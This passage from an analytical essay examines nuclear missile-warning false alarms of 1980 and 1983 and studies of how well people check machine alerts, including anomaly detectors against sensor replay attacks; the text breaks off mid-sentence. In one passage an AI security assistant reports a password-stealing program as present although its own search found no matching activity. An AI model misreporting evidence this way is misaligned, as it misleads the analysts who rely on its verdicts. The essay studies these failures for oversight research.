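NORAD then returned its computers to their 3 June configuration to reproduce the fault. On the afternoon of 6 June, the display at SAC showed 2,000 intercontinental missiles, the Pentagon's showed 6, and the one at the Pentagon's alternate command center showed 2,020. SAC's crews started their engines again within two minutes. This time NORAD formally reported no attack after three and a half minutes, and the conference ended half a minute later. SAC's own alert lasted 17 minutes, ending after the false numbers had stopped.

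Accounts of this second alarm conflict. Hart and Goldwater put its start at 3:38 p.m. Eastern time, while NORAD's paper gives 19:49, which would be 3:49 p.m. Eastern if that is Greenwich time. GAO lists 6 June among the Threat Assessment Conferences. This is probably a mistake, because the White House's *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), written the same day, reports that the response stayed below that level, and Hart and Goldwater's list omits the date.

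The cause of the false alarms is not fully settled. The published explanation is that a faulty 46-cent chip replaced zeros with 2s in the missile counts. The chip may well have been the main cause, but that substitution can't produce the 6 missiles shown at the Pentagon, or the 9,000 that had appeared for a few seconds at the alternate command center on 28 May. Brown also told Carter in July that NORAD had been unable to make the suspected circuit fail again in tests.

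After 3 June, engineers installed a program to catch the error if it recurred, but it did not stop the recurrence on 6 June. NORAD later added a display of its outgoing messages and an alarm that sounded if one of them reported missiles. SAC's duty officer now had to compare NORAD's data with the direct sensor data under most conditions. According to NORAD's paper, SAC would raise its readiness only if NORAD expressed confidence in the warning or direct data supported it. Because either condition was enough, an error that convinced NORAD could still have sent the crews to their aircraft.

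The military's full set of revised procedures is still secret. The government declassified the Defense Department's progress report *False Missile Alerts* (1980) in January 2025, but the passage on those procedures is blacked out.

### 26 September 1983

In the Soviet case, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty near Moscow at the control center for the Oko missile-warning satellites. A siren sounded and a red screen displayed the word "launch". Petrov recalled in the BBC's *Stanislav Petrov* that the computer rated the alert's reliability as "highest". Over the next few minutes, the computer reported four more missiles and changed its message from "launch" to "missile strike".

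The United States had launched nothing. According to the broadcaster RFE/RL, a satellite had registered sunlight reflected from cloud tops as a launch, and the program meant to filter out such reflections had failed. The "highest" rating came from the same system, so it did not independently confirm the launch. If the reflections caused all five detections, the later ones also added little evidence.

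Petrov decided the alarm was false, and he gave several reasons over the years. Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm* lists three: he expected an American attack to begin with a barrage rather than five missiles, he doubted the satellite technology, and the ground radars detected nothing.

Petrov can't have learned much from the radars when he first had to judge the alert. He decided in less than five minutes, according to Peace Magazine's *Colonel Petrov's Good Judgment*, and at that point real missiles from the United States would still have been below the radars' horizon.

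Petrov may also have had help from operators who watched for missiles on monitors. PIR Center's *The feat of lieutenant colonel Petrov* (2020), a sceptical Russian account, points out that his story about them changed. In some interviews he said he was forbidden to use what they told him, while in others he said their failure to confirm a launch helped him decide. If their pictures came from the same satellites, the pictures would have bypassed the classification software but still shown the glare.

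That leaves the number of missiles and his doubts about the system. Petrov had unusually good grounds for those doubts. Russia Matters' *Nuclear Near Miss* (2018) describes him as a software engineer who spent most of his time fine-tuning Oko's programs, and reports that the system entered service in late 1982, before it was fully ready. But general doubts about a system don't show that a particular alert is false.

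Petrov's argument from the small number of missiles was reasonable that night, but it would have failed in both large American false alarms, when screens showed hundreds or thousands of missiles. It would also fail if an attacker began with a few missiles aimed at the leadership, which Soviet planners feared. Petrov said he had relied more on gut feeling than on logic, according to WGBH's *The Unsung Soviet Officer Who Averted Nuclear War* (2017).

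### What Petrov could decide

According to WGBH, Petrov recorded a malfunction instead of notifying his superiors. But in an interview that PIR Center quotes, he said he telephoned them after two minutes and told them the alarm was false. Peace Magazine reports that an alert had already gone automatically to the General Staff, so in either case he could not have kept the warning from his superiors, only told them what he thought of it.

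Many accounts credit Stanislav Petrov with preventing, or possibly preventing, a nuclear war. *The Man Who Saved the World*, by NTI, a US group that works to reduce nuclear risks, says only that he may have prevented one. The BBC considers that retaliation would have been almost certain in the political climate of 1983.

PIR Center disagrees. It says Petrov's duties did not include analysing the situation; he had to report the alarm to the main warning center, which would check it against other sensors before anything went to the leadership. Vasily Lata, a retired general, told PIR Center that the satellites were still in trial operation and that the military had not yet connected them to the chain for ordering a response.

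Podvig praises Petrov's decision but doubts that it averted a war. At least three more levels of command would have assessed the warning. He argues that Soviet forces planned to absorb an attack and then retaliate, so a false warning could at most have led to a preliminary command to prepare the forces. A launch would have required nuclear explosions on Soviet territory. This fits PIR Center's account of the chain of command, but nobody can know what frightened leaders would have done if Petrov had confirmed the attack.

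The table applies the four requirements to both nights.

| Requirement | SAC, 3 June 1980 | Petrov, 26 September 1983 |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Direct data from satellites and some radars | Almost none at first; the radars could not yet have detected the missiles |
| Skill | Officers recognised false data within minutes | He knew the software well, but had never faced such an alarm |
| Time | Enough to judge the data, but not to complete the formal procedure | Enough for a judgement, but not to wait for radar |
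| Authority | The controller could halt the bombers, but had to alert them before checking | He could give his opinion, but not withdraw the alert |

SAC's officers could check their alert. Petrov made an informed guess, and it was right.

### How much time a missile leaves

The time for a check depends on where the missile starts and which sensor detects it. The National Security Archive gives these warning times for US systems of the 1960s and 1970s:

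| System | Warning before impact |
|---|---|
| Infrared satellites, intercontinental missiles | 25–30 minutes |
| Northern radars, intercontinental missiles | About 15 minutes |
| Early coastal radars, submarine-launched missiles | 3–7 minutes |

As Brzezinski understood it, a president's time to order retaliation was also three to seven minutes. If the missiles came from a submarine close to the coast, the decision alone could use up all the warning time.

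On 3 October 1979, a falling rocket body showed up on a radar in Oregon as a submarine-launched missile. Colonel William Odom, Brzezinski's military assistant, took the call at four in the morning. He later wrote that it made him "wonder how to use the remaining four or five minutes" (National Security Archive, *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call*, 2022). The alert could in principle have been checked against satellite data, because a falling rocket body has no launch exhaust for a satellite to detect. But somebody would have had to make the comparison and pass on the answer within those minutes.

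The quick check on 3 June 1980 was fast enough by these times, since NORAD reported within three minutes of the first false display that no sensor had detected anything. But the formal procedure was far too slow. The first conference began after 14 minutes, by which time missiles from a nearby submarine could have landed. NORAD's formal "no" came after 29 minutes, about the flight time of an intercontinental missile. Hart and Goldwater add that submarine-launched missiles could destroy many of the ground sensors and command posts early in an attack, so an officer might lose the means to check before time ran out.

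A military can gain time to check a warning by taking steps that it can reverse. In the 1950s and 1960s, the US kept armed bombers in the air. By 1980 it kept them on the ground and relied on early warning to get them off in time, so, as Brown explained to Carter, their alert status had to go up on any warning, however unlikely. Crews can start their engines while officers check the warning, then shut them down if it is false.

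These steps are themselves risky, because the other side may see bombers preparing to take off and raise its own alert. In 1980, reporters asked the Pentagon whether a false alarm could set off such a chain reaction. A defence official would not rule it out and said he hoped the Soviet safeguards were as good as the American ones.

A missile launched from a silo can't be called back, so officers have to check an alert before launching. How long they have depends on policy as well as the flight time of the incoming missiles. Bruce Blair argued that the US weakened its safeguards in the late 1970s, when it built the option of launching under attack into its war plans. A country that waits for nuclear explosions before retaliating, as Podvig believes the Soviet Union would have done, gives its officers much longer to check and gets evidence that a faulty display can't imitate. But it has to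 build forces that can survive a first strike, and if the warning was true, it takes that strike before it responds.

### A fused verdict in place of a count

If SAC's screen in 1980 had shown the output of a learned fusion model instead of a count of missiles, the chip could have failed in the same way, because it handled the messages after the analysis was complete. But its errors would have been harder to notice, because a confidence score that the chip had changed from 00% to 22% would have looked normal, unlike a missile count that jumped from 2 to 200 and then to 2,020.

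An error inside the model could be even harder to spot, because even nonsensical data can produce an ordinary-looking verdict. If one model supplied all the command posts, their screens would all show the same wrong answer instead of contradicting one another. Brown's temporary fix in June 1980 had this side effect, because the backup computer gave every command post the same information. That helped officers coordinate but removed one of the three clues they had used on 3 June.

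On 3 June, officers at NORAD could look at the sensor data and tell the other command posts that nothing was there. Podvig argues that if NORAD's own assessment came from a sophisticated algorithm that nobody there could explain, calling NORAD might not settle whether an alert was real.

Direct sensor feeds would solve part of this if crews could still interpret them. In 1979 and the first half of 1980, the command posts held 3,703 routine display conferences, almost seven a day, mostly about real objects or heat sources that were not a threat. The work was tedious but gave officers constant practice in judging sensor data, and software that removes most false tracks would also remove most of that practice. Officers had much less experience of computer errors, which NORAD thought happened two or three times a year, though it had kept no records of them before June 1980.

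If developers had trained a learned model on examples of sunlight on high clouds, it might have given the 1983 alert a lower score than the "highest" that the Soviet software gave it. But Petrov's alarm came from a rare alignment of sun, cloud and satellite, and developers can leave a rare case out of a training set as easily as out of a hand-written filter.

### Does a human in the loop help?

Brown told Carter that he was confident the "human safeguards" would catch every false alert, whatever its cause, and that there was no chance of an irreversible step based on ambiguous computer data. Hart and Goldwater similarly concluded that in June 1980 the electronics had produced false information but "the human part correctly evaluated it". NTI gives Petrov's pause similar credit.

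Podvig draws nearly the opposite conclusion from the June 1980 false alarm, that having a human in the loop guarantees very little. The officers had direct data showing no attack, yet they gave great weight to a screen of random numbers. He also thinks their procedures shaped their judgement. If a military assumes that an attack could come at any minute, its checklists and training will lead people to treat a warning as real. He isn't convinced that AI fundamentally changes this, since officers have depended on computer-processed information for decades, and he considers the design of the command network and the assumptions behind it more important.

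The two sides disagree partly because they apply different standards. Brown and the senators judge the response by whether anyone took an irreversible step, and nobody did. Podvig points out that the officers did not stop the false alarm as soon as they had the evidence. He judges SAC's controller somewhat harshly, since the controller's orders told him to alert the bombers first. But the record supports Podvig's main point, because a person with a separate source of data protected SAC that night. If the screen had shown only a fused result, that officer would have had nothing to check it against.

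Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford who studied these accidents, thought Brown was too confident. According to the National Security Archive's summary, Sagan argued that the same false alarms could have ended worse if the Soviet Union had been testing missiles at the time, or if relations had been more tense. Hart and Goldwater also asked whether controllers confused by stray data could have recognised a real attack that followed it, and Brown did not want repeated false alarms to teach officers to ignore a true alarm.

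The history is also too short to establish how reliable people are. Officers avoided disaster in November 1979, on 3 and 6 June 1980, and in September 1983. Even if they failed half the time, they would get through four such alarms in a row one time in 16. The record is also biased towards success, because if one of these alarms had ended in nuclear war, there might be nobody left to study it. Experiments on automation bias can test far more people on a similar decision, but the participants don't believe that missiles are on the way.

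## How well do people check machine alerts?

Experiments have measured how often people catch a machine's mistakes. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output over other available evidence. It leads to errors of commission, when people act on a wrong alert, and errors of omission, when they overlook an event because no alert came. People can also reject a machine's correct advice, which is called algorithm aversion.

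Relying too heavily on automated systems and rejecting their correct outputs have both contributed to deaths in air defence. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) cites two accidents with Patriot missiles in 2003 that killed three people. The identification software failed, and crews were used to relying on the automatic settings. In 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner with 290 people on board. According to *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected the identification under extreme stress.

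### Friend or enemy in ten seconds

Horowitz and Kahn ran their experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. Participants looked at pictures of aircraft and used the shape of the wings and tail to decide whether each belonged to their own military or an enemy's. They did five practice rounds with feedback and then ten test rounds, with 7 or 10 seconds for each and part of the aircraft hidden. In most rounds, after giving a first answer, they received advice from an AI system or a human analyst, described either as extensively tested or as still in testing. They could then keep their answer or switch. The researchers randomised whether the advice was right.

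Participants switched answers in 23% of the rounds with advice. When the advice came from AI, the estimated rate was 20% among people who knew least about AI, 25% among those who knew somewhat more, and 16% among those who knew most. Horowitz and Kahn attribute this pattern to beginners overestimating how well they understand the technology.

Switching isn't always a mistake, though. On average, participants got 2.65 of the five practice rounds right, hardly better than guessing, and people who can't tell the aircraft apart have little reason to reject advice.

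In 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the original sample. They measured automation bias only in the easier rounds, where participants could check the advice against the picture. When the AI's advice was wrong, the public followed it an estimated 18% of the time and the cadets 8%. The cadets also switched answers almost twice as often when the adviser was described as extensively tested, while the description made almost no difference to the public.

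Military training may explain the gap, as Kahn and colleagues suggest, but the cadets were also much better at the task, scoring 77% in practice against 52% for the comparison group. The analysis adjusts for practice scores, but it can't separate the effect of training from other differences between people who choose West Point and those who don't.

Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of rounds. That figure is probably too high. The analysis uses 516 cadet rounds, which is about the total number of easier rounds with AI advice. It therefore seems to include rounds in which the advice matched the cadet's first answer. A cadet who was right from the start and kept that answer would then count as having rejected correct advice.

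### Does adding a person improve on the machine?

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. They express each difference as Hedges' $g$, which is roughly

$$g = \frac{\text{average score of one group} - \text{average score of the other}}{\text{standard deviation of the scores}}.$$

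A $g$ of 0.5 means the averages differ by half the typical spread between scores. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, using AI agents for most of the searching and data extraction across 420 papers.

| People with AI, compared with | 2024 analysis | 2026 analysis |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| Whichever was better alone, people or AI | −0.23 | −0.35 |

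AI usually helped people, but a person and an AI working together usually did worse than the better of the two alone. Results varied widely between experiments, and in the 2026 analysis the comparison with the better of the two uses only 171 of the 1,955 effect sizes.

The 2024 analysis also found that people and AI working together beat either alone when the people were better at the task ($g$ = +0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better ($g$ = −0.54). One set of experiments shows both patterns with the same design. At spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI alone 73% and the two together 69%. At identifying birds, people alone were right 81% of the time, the AI alone 73% and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust the machine.

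On routine tracks, a warning crew might therefore make the results of good software slightly worse. But the main reason to have a crew is to catch the unusual case in which the software is badly wrong, and an average over mostly ordinary cases is little evidence of how well a crew would do that.

### When the advice is wrong

Some of the worst results come from radiology. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms, each with a suggested rating that supposedly came from an AI. The radiologists could check each suggestion against the mammogram itself. The first ten suggestions were right, which built trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers were 80% accurate when the suggestion was right and 20% accurate when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, accuracy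 fell from 82% to 46%.

Doctors did much better when the error was obvious. In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025) had 38 intensive-care physicians treat simulated patients. The physicians could examine a mannequin, a chart and a vital-signs monitor, and they had no time pressure. In two of six cases, the AI recommended a dangerously high or low dose. The physicians said they would stop 83% of the unsafe recommendations, but also 29% of the safe ones.

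A check with those error rates is weak evidence. The physicians approved 71% of safe recommendations and 17% of unsafe ones, so their approval multiplies the odds that a recommendation is safe by 0.71/0.17, or about 4. The confirming sensor in the earlier illustration multiplied the odds of an attack by 99.

Eye-tracking data from half the physicians suggest how they caught the errors. When the AI's advice was unsafe, they looked more at its screen but no more at the chart or the monitor. They apparently recognised an absurd dose from what they already knew, without checking the patient's data again. A crew could recognise an absurd alert in the same way, but not a false track that looks like an ordinary missile.

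A machine can also fail gradually. In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) asked 30 physicians and 18 final-year medical students to classify heart sounds as normal or abnormal with help from an AI, which they were told was 96% accurate. Its actual accuracy was 90% in the first block of ten recordings, then 60%, 50% and 0% in the next three. Each block used the same ten recordings, and participants could replay them, so the task itself got no harder until the last block, when the accompanying picture no longer matched the sound.

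The participants' accuracy fell from 81% to 58%. Afterwards, only six of the 48 said without being asked that the AI had got worse, and 18 said so when asked directly. Participants' confidence in their own judgement fell faster than their trust in the AI.

Other studies found smaller effects. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, a radiography study, wrong feedback lowered accuracy by about 5 percentage points overall and by 10 among students, while correct feedback raised it by 13 overall. In the pilot study *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, participants, who were mostly nurses, rated wrong recommendations as less trustworthy but still accepted half of them.

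*Managing the unexpected* (2025) studied control-room operators responding to alarms, which is closer to a warning crew's work. AI decision support looked promising in the simpler scenarios, but in the hardest one, operators were most likely to succeed when they had a display that ranked the alarms and a set of paper procedures.

A missile-warning crew would have far less time than the doctors had, and it isn't clear how that would affect their checking. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathologists, describes earlier findings on time pressure and automation bias as contradictory.

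### The analysts who check for nuclear tests

Analysts at the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO) in Vienna review automatic alerts daily. The organization's software groups signals from its monitoring stations into possible events. The analysts then examine the recordings, reject false events, correct the locations of real ones and add events the software missed.

Analysts rejected more than half of the automatically detected events in one ten-year record. In *Expert-Guided Class-Conditional Goodness-of-Fit Scores for Interpretable Classification with Informative Missingness*, Cohen, Steinberg and colleagues (2026) compared 587,407 events from the first automatic list with the list that analysts had reviewed, and only 42% had a match. The automatic list contained about 160 events a day, of which more than 90 were false.

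Stations that recorded nothing give analysts one of their main clues about whether an event is real. The older software built events only from the stations that had detected something. An analyst also considers which other stations should have detected an event of that size and location, and rejects the event if too many of them did not.

*Signal-based Bayesian Seismic Monitoring* (2017) gives a rough measure of what the review adds. It compares several lists with a fuller catalogue. Most of the events in that catalogue don't appear on any of the CTBTO's lists.

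| List | Listed events that were in the catalogue | Catalogue events that were listed |
|---|---|---|
| Older software | 51% | 6.4% |
| NET-VISA | 54.7% | 7.3% |
| After analysts' review | nearly all | 9% |
| SIGVISA, a research system | 51% | 19.3% |

The analysts started from the older software's list and removed nearly all its false events. The software had found only 6.4% of the events in the catalogue and the reviewed list contained 9%, so the analysts must have added at least a quarter of the catalogue events on that list. SIGVISA, which works from the raw signals instead of processed detections, found twice as many catalogue events as the analysts did, but it also reported many false events.

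Two studies from the CTBTO's data centre also found events that the review had missed. The researchers searched for signals resembling those of known earthquakes and gave some of the candidates to analysts. In *Perspectives of cross correlation in seismic monitoring at the International Data Centre* (2011), an analyst checked 40 candidates from the period after a large earthquake and confirmed 37 as new events. In *International Data Centre* (2012), 38 of 109 candidates were new events. The researchers chose which candidates to check, so these figures don't give an overall miss rate, but they show errors of omission, because analysts could recognise the events once a program pointed them out.

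NET-VISA is a statistical model that weighs how probable an event is against which stations did and didn't detect it. According to the CTBTO's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), a working group of member states has approved its list of events as the analysts' new starting point. The 2017 comparison suggests a modest gain, although the software has changed since. Analysts will still be able to check the list against the recordings.

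| | Test-ban monitoring | US missile warning |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts to review | About 160 a day | Thousands of possible incidents a month |
| Share that are real | 42% | About one launch per 1,200 false alarms; never a nuclear attack |
| Time for a first judgement | Hours or days | About four minutes |

Nuclear explosions are very rare in the test-ban data too, but analysts get daily practice from earthquakes. They check both in much the same way, by asking whether the signals from different stations fit together.

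### The analysts who check for intrusions

*It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026) describes a security operations centre, where analysts review alerts about possible computer break-ins. The centre deployed an AI assistant to draft a verdict on each alert. The analyst and the assistant disagreed outright on seven alerts, all of which the assistant had marked "malicious" and the analyst closed as benign. Six of these disagreements were judgement calls, and one was a clear error by the assistant.

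In that case, a computer contacted a harmless service that reports a user's internet address. A rule flagged this because some password-stealing programs use the same service. The alert's documentation linked to one such program as an example, and the assistant reported it as though it were on the computer. The assistant wrote that the traffic matched the program's behaviour, although its draft also recorded that a search of the computer found no matching activity.

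The analyst caught this error, but a count of disagreements leaves out cases where the assistant was wrong and the analyst agreed. *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (2026), a survey of related work, describes human oversight as the safeguard most often proposed and least often evaluated in its field. It cites a small test in which expert reviewers judged deliberately false threat reports to be genuine as often as they did authentic ones.

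Even careful review of alerts can lower the detection rate. *Toward Responsible AI-Augmented Cyber Defense* (2026) simulates a system that detects 98.4% of attacks and raises a false alarm in 14.3% of harmless cases. If analysts review every alert and recognise 90% of the real ones, false alarms fall to 0.7%, but detection falls to about 89% (0.984 × 0.90). These figures are assumptions rather than measurements, but the trade-off applies to any reviewer who sometimes dismisses a real event.

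### When explanations help

Designers often propose that a system should explain its alerts. Research summarised in *Trusting the Tool* (2026) shows fairly clearly that explanations reduce over-reliance when they make checking the answer easier than solving the problem alone, but can increase it otherwise.

In 2023 Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues had people find the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI that was sometimes wrong. People followed fewer of its wrong answers when the maze was hard and an explanation made the AI's route easy to check. By contrast, Gagan Bansal and colleagues found in 2021 that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's answer whether or not it was right.

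An analyst can check the claim "Satellite A recorded a rising heat source at these coordinates at 04:03" in seconds if the missile alert links to the images. "The brightness profile is typical of a missile" is harder to check but may sound just as convincing. The security assistant's claim about the password stealer was persuasive in this way, but an analyst could refute it because the record of the search was available.

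Cohen and colleagues built a seismic classifier whose reasons an analyst can check. If $\pi_s$ is the probability that station $s$ would detect an event of the proposed size and place, part of the event's score is

$$\sum_{\text{detected}} \log \pi_s + \sum_{\text{silent}} \log(1 - \pi_s).$$

A silent station that had a 95% chance of detecting the event lowers the score by 3.0, while one with a 10% chance lowers it by 0.1. An analyst can see which station counted most against the event and look at its recording. With a threshold that kept 95% of real events, the classifier rejected 59% of false ones. A less transparent model that also used the raw station data rejected 72%. In a year with 61,658 automatic events and the usual mix of real and false ones, the transparent classifier would spare analysts about 21,000 false events and lose about 1,300 real ones.

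The two meta-analyses differ on explanations. The first found no significant effect. In the second, explanations were associated with a larger improvement over people working alone, although Vaccaro and colleagues call that analysis exploratory. That result could occur even if explanations only persuade people to follow the AI more often. When an AI is usually right, following it more often raises people's average score, but it also means they follow it more when it is wrong.

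The model's explanation of an alert comes from the same system as the alert. If a radar has a hidden bias of 3 km, the explanation may include the biased altitude as a reason to believe the alert. An analyst can use the explanation to decide where to look, but checking the alert requires evidence that the fault hasn't affected.

### Five proposals for better checking

*Trusting the Tool* reports that people over-rely on a machine less when they make their own judgement before seeing its answer, but Schlicker and colleagues tested this and found no benefit. Half of their participants classified each heart sound before they saw the AI's answer. In the last block, where the AI was always wrong, this group was right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for the other group. The participants in the aircraft experiments also answered first, and some still changed their answers to match wrong advice.

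In the heart-sound study, people's first answers stayed about as accurate as the AI got worse, but accuracy fell when they revised those answers. A warning centre could therefore record the analyst's first judgement and report it to superiors alongside the machine's, without asking the analyst to combine the two.

Suppose two reviewers on separate teams each accept a wrong alert 18% of the time, the public's rate in the aircraft task. If their errors are independent, both will accept it only about 3% of the time. But *Human-AI Teaming Under Deception* (2025) warns that one flawed AI can mislead several operators in the same way. The joint rate could then be as high as 18%. To prevent this, one team has to work from the sensor data without seeing the AI's verdict, because putting the teams in different rooms won't keep their errors independent if both see it.

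People can miss a machine's errors even when they have the raw data. The radiologists had the images and still followed wrong suggestions. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people were less likely to correct an AI's errors when a correction took extra work. A crew with four minutes to report is more likely to use sensor readings that are already on the screen than ones it has to request.

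**Seeded false alerts.** Airport security systems insert images of weapons into X-rays of real bags and tell the screener immediately afterwards that the weapon was not real. Copying this in missile warning would be dangerous, because simulated missiles on a live display caused the false alarm of November 1979. It could also teach crews to assume that any attack on their screens is a drill. With one simulated attack a week and one real attack in a century, that assumption would be right 5,200 times out of 5,201.

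During routine work, a supervisor could attach a wrong machine verdict to the recording of a known fire or space launch and count how often analysts corrected it. This would be a safer way to measure checking than showing analysts a simulated attack.

J. Elin Bahner and colleagues found in 2008 that people who had experienced an aid's failures during training checked its later advice more thoroughly, though not always thoroughly enough. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* reports three experiments with a fictitious medical AI in which warnings reduced the influence of its errors. General lessons about AI may be less useful, since people with a little knowledge of AI relied on it more than people with none in Horowitz and Kahn's data.

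### When real events almost never come

People miss rare things even when they are looking for them. In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked volunteers to find tools among overlapping objects in images resembling baggage X-rays. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when only one in 100 did.

People can also lose skill when a machine does the work. In 2025 Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues studied colonoscopies that doctors in Poland performed without AI, comparing those done before their clinics began using AI for other patients with those done after. The share in which the doctors found precancerous growths fell from 28% to 22%. The study was observational, so differences between the patients may explain part of the fall, but it measured experienced doctors doing their normal work.

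Reliable automation makes checking harder. Lyell and Coiera, in a review cited by Kahn and colleagues, reported that people made more automation-bias errors with an aid that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied.

Whether real launches or false alerts are rare for a missile-warning crew depends on how many false alarms the software removes. With 1,200 false alarms for every launch, almost every alert is false, and the more likely mistake is to dismiss a real missile. If software removed 99.99% of the false alarms, about nine in ten of the remaining alerts would be real launches. False alerts would then be rare, and the crew would be in much the same position as the radiologists after ten correct suggestions.

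## Can machine-learning anomaly detection protect the system?

People often miss a machine's errors, so several authors have proposed using a second machine to look for them. This second machine, called the "guard" here, would be an anomaly detector, a model of normal data that flags whatever departs from it. It would monitor the warning system's sensor data for signs of malfunction or tampering.

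In *Assessing and Managing the Benefits and Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, a paper for NTI, Hruby and Miller (2021) suggest that AI could detect error patterns that reveal a faulty warning system, and perhaps how to fix it. Agahi makes a similar suggestion about faulty sensors and cites UNIDIR (2023), a report from the UN's disarmament research institute. But that report says only that AI could make anomaly detection in early warning more accurate. NTI (2025) gives a reason to want such protection. Its scientific advisers worry that keeping a human in the loop won't be enough if AI and other new technologies make the information people rely on less reliable.

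These are proposals. The measured results come from industrial plants and simulations.

### From readings to a flag

An anomaly detector first learns normal behaviour from a long record with no known faults, so it doesn't need examples of faults. This is its main advantage here, because warning systems have failed too rarely to provide many examples, and Hruby and Miller caution that developers would have to construct simulated failures carefully.

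In use, the guard compares live readings with what its model of normal behaviour implies. Some guards predict the next reading from the ones before it. Others use an autoencoder, a network that compresses a stretch of readings into a short list of numbers and then rebuilds the readings from that list. Because it has practised only on normal data, it should rebuild abnormal data badly. For $n$ sensors over a window of $w$ steps, the score is the average error:

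$$e_t = \frac{1}{nw}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\;\sum_{k=t-w+1}^{t} \lvert x_i(k) - \hat{x}_i(k)\rvert,$$

where $x_i(k)$ is what sensor $i$ reported at step $k$ and $\hat{x}_i(k)$ is the model's version. This is the residual test again, with a learned model in place of the filter's equations.

A single large error may be noise, so the guard accumulates errors over time. Averaging over a window does this. Another common method, the cumulative sum, adds up the amounts by which the errors exceed an allowance $b$ and never lets the total fall below zero:

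$$S_t = \max(0,\; S_{t-1} + e_t - b).$$

Suppose the error averages 1 on healthy data and 1.5 after a fault, and $b$ is 1.25. On healthy data the total keeps falling back towards zero. After the fault the total rises by about 0.25 a step, so it crosses a threshold of 5 after about 20 steps. A threshold of 10 would produce fewer false flags but take about 40 steps to flag the fault. Developers usually set the threshold from healthy data kept out of training, for example at the level that one healthy score in 1,000 exceeds.

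### A reactor that seemed to be running

In *An Unsupervised Deep XAI Framework for Localization of Concurrent Replay Attacks*, Vasili, Dahm and Chatzidakis (2025) tested an autoencoder on recordings from Purdue University's small research reactor. In their scenario, an attacker replays 20 seconds of earlier readings five times in a row during an emergency shutdown to make operators believe that the reactor is still at high power. The Stuxnet malware, discovered in 2010, similarly sent recorded normal data to a nuclear facility's monitoring system during an attack.

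The guard reconstructs nine signals from the last ten seconds of data. Three measure power or neutron activity, three give control rod positions, and three record whether each rod is moving in, moving out or still. The tests replayed between one and six of these signals. The table shows the share of seconds that the guard classified correctly.

| Threshold | No replay | One signal replayed | Six signals replayed |
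|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 65% | 77% | 77% |
| 0.10 | 93% | 97% | 97% |
| 0.15 | 97% | 96% | 98% |
| 0.20 | 98% | 88% | 98% |
| 0.25 | 98% | 86% | 98% |

Vasili and colleagues favour a threshold of 0.15. The percentages overstate the guard's performance, because the replay fills only 100 of roughly 800 seconds in each recording. A program that never flagged anything would be right 87.5% of the time, slightly more often than the guard was for one replayed signal at a threshold of 0.25. Even at 0.15, the guard wrongly flags 3% of normal seconds. At that rate, it would wrongly flag about 2,600 seconds a day, though many would run together into single episodes.

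After the guard raises a flag, another program identifies the false signals. It replaces different combinations of signals with their expected behaviour during a shutdown and calculates how much each signal contributes to the error. The program correctly marked 95% to 99% of the length of each replayed signal. It took about ten seconds to start marking them and continued for about ten seconds after the replay ended. A missile-warning crew with four minutes to report could tolerate a delay of that size.

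However, Vasili and colleagues deliberately left the three rod-movement signals unaltered so that the guard could detect a deviation. Those signals showed rods moving into the core while the replayed ones showed steady power, a combination that no normal recording contains. If the attacker had replayed all nine signals from steady operation, the guard's inputs would have looked like steady operation. An earlier detector from the same group had a narrower version of this weakness, because it predicted one critical signal from the others and so depended on the attacker leaving that signal unaltered.

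### A forecaster with no knowledge of the plant

Training an anomaly detector requires a long record of the plant's normal operation. Anand, Nguyen and Pappas (2026) avoid the need for one in *Attack Detection using Time Series Foundation Models* by using TimesFM, a forecasting model that Google trained on billions of data points from many fields. It can forecast a new series without further training. They propose using it alongside a conventional detector based on the plant's equations.

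The simplest test simulates a weight on a spring with three sensors. On clean data, the TimesFM detector raised false alarms at 0.5% of steps and the conventional detector at 2.8%. The simulated attacker then replayed a recording on all three sensors from step 71. The TimesFM detector raised steady alarms from step 91. The conventional detector raised them only from step 91 to step 93, then classified the replay as normal.

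That is a delay of 20 steps, and the recording was 21 steps long. The spring takes about 21 steps per oscillation, so the recording began almost exactly in phase with the live signal. The detector may therefore have responded to the point where the recording restarted, which would come later in a longer recording. The alarms may also have persisted partly because the program stops updating the forecaster's history during an alarm, to keep bad data out of it. The same rule could make a false alarm slow to clear.

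In a simulated power grid with 34 measurements, the TimesFM detector raised alarms throughout a replay, while the conventional detector raised them only near the start. The false-alarm rate was somewhat higher than intended. Anand and colleagues attribute this to a short calibration period.

TimesFM forecasts each channel separately. It can detect when a radar track departs from its own past behavior, but it does not model how the radar should agree with an infrared sensor. The reactor guard's evidence came from agreement between signals.

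### How scoring inflated the results

Many published results for anomaly detectors are too good, because of how researchers counted successes. The usual score combines precision, the share of flagged points that are really anomalous, with recall, the share of anomalous points that the detector flagged:
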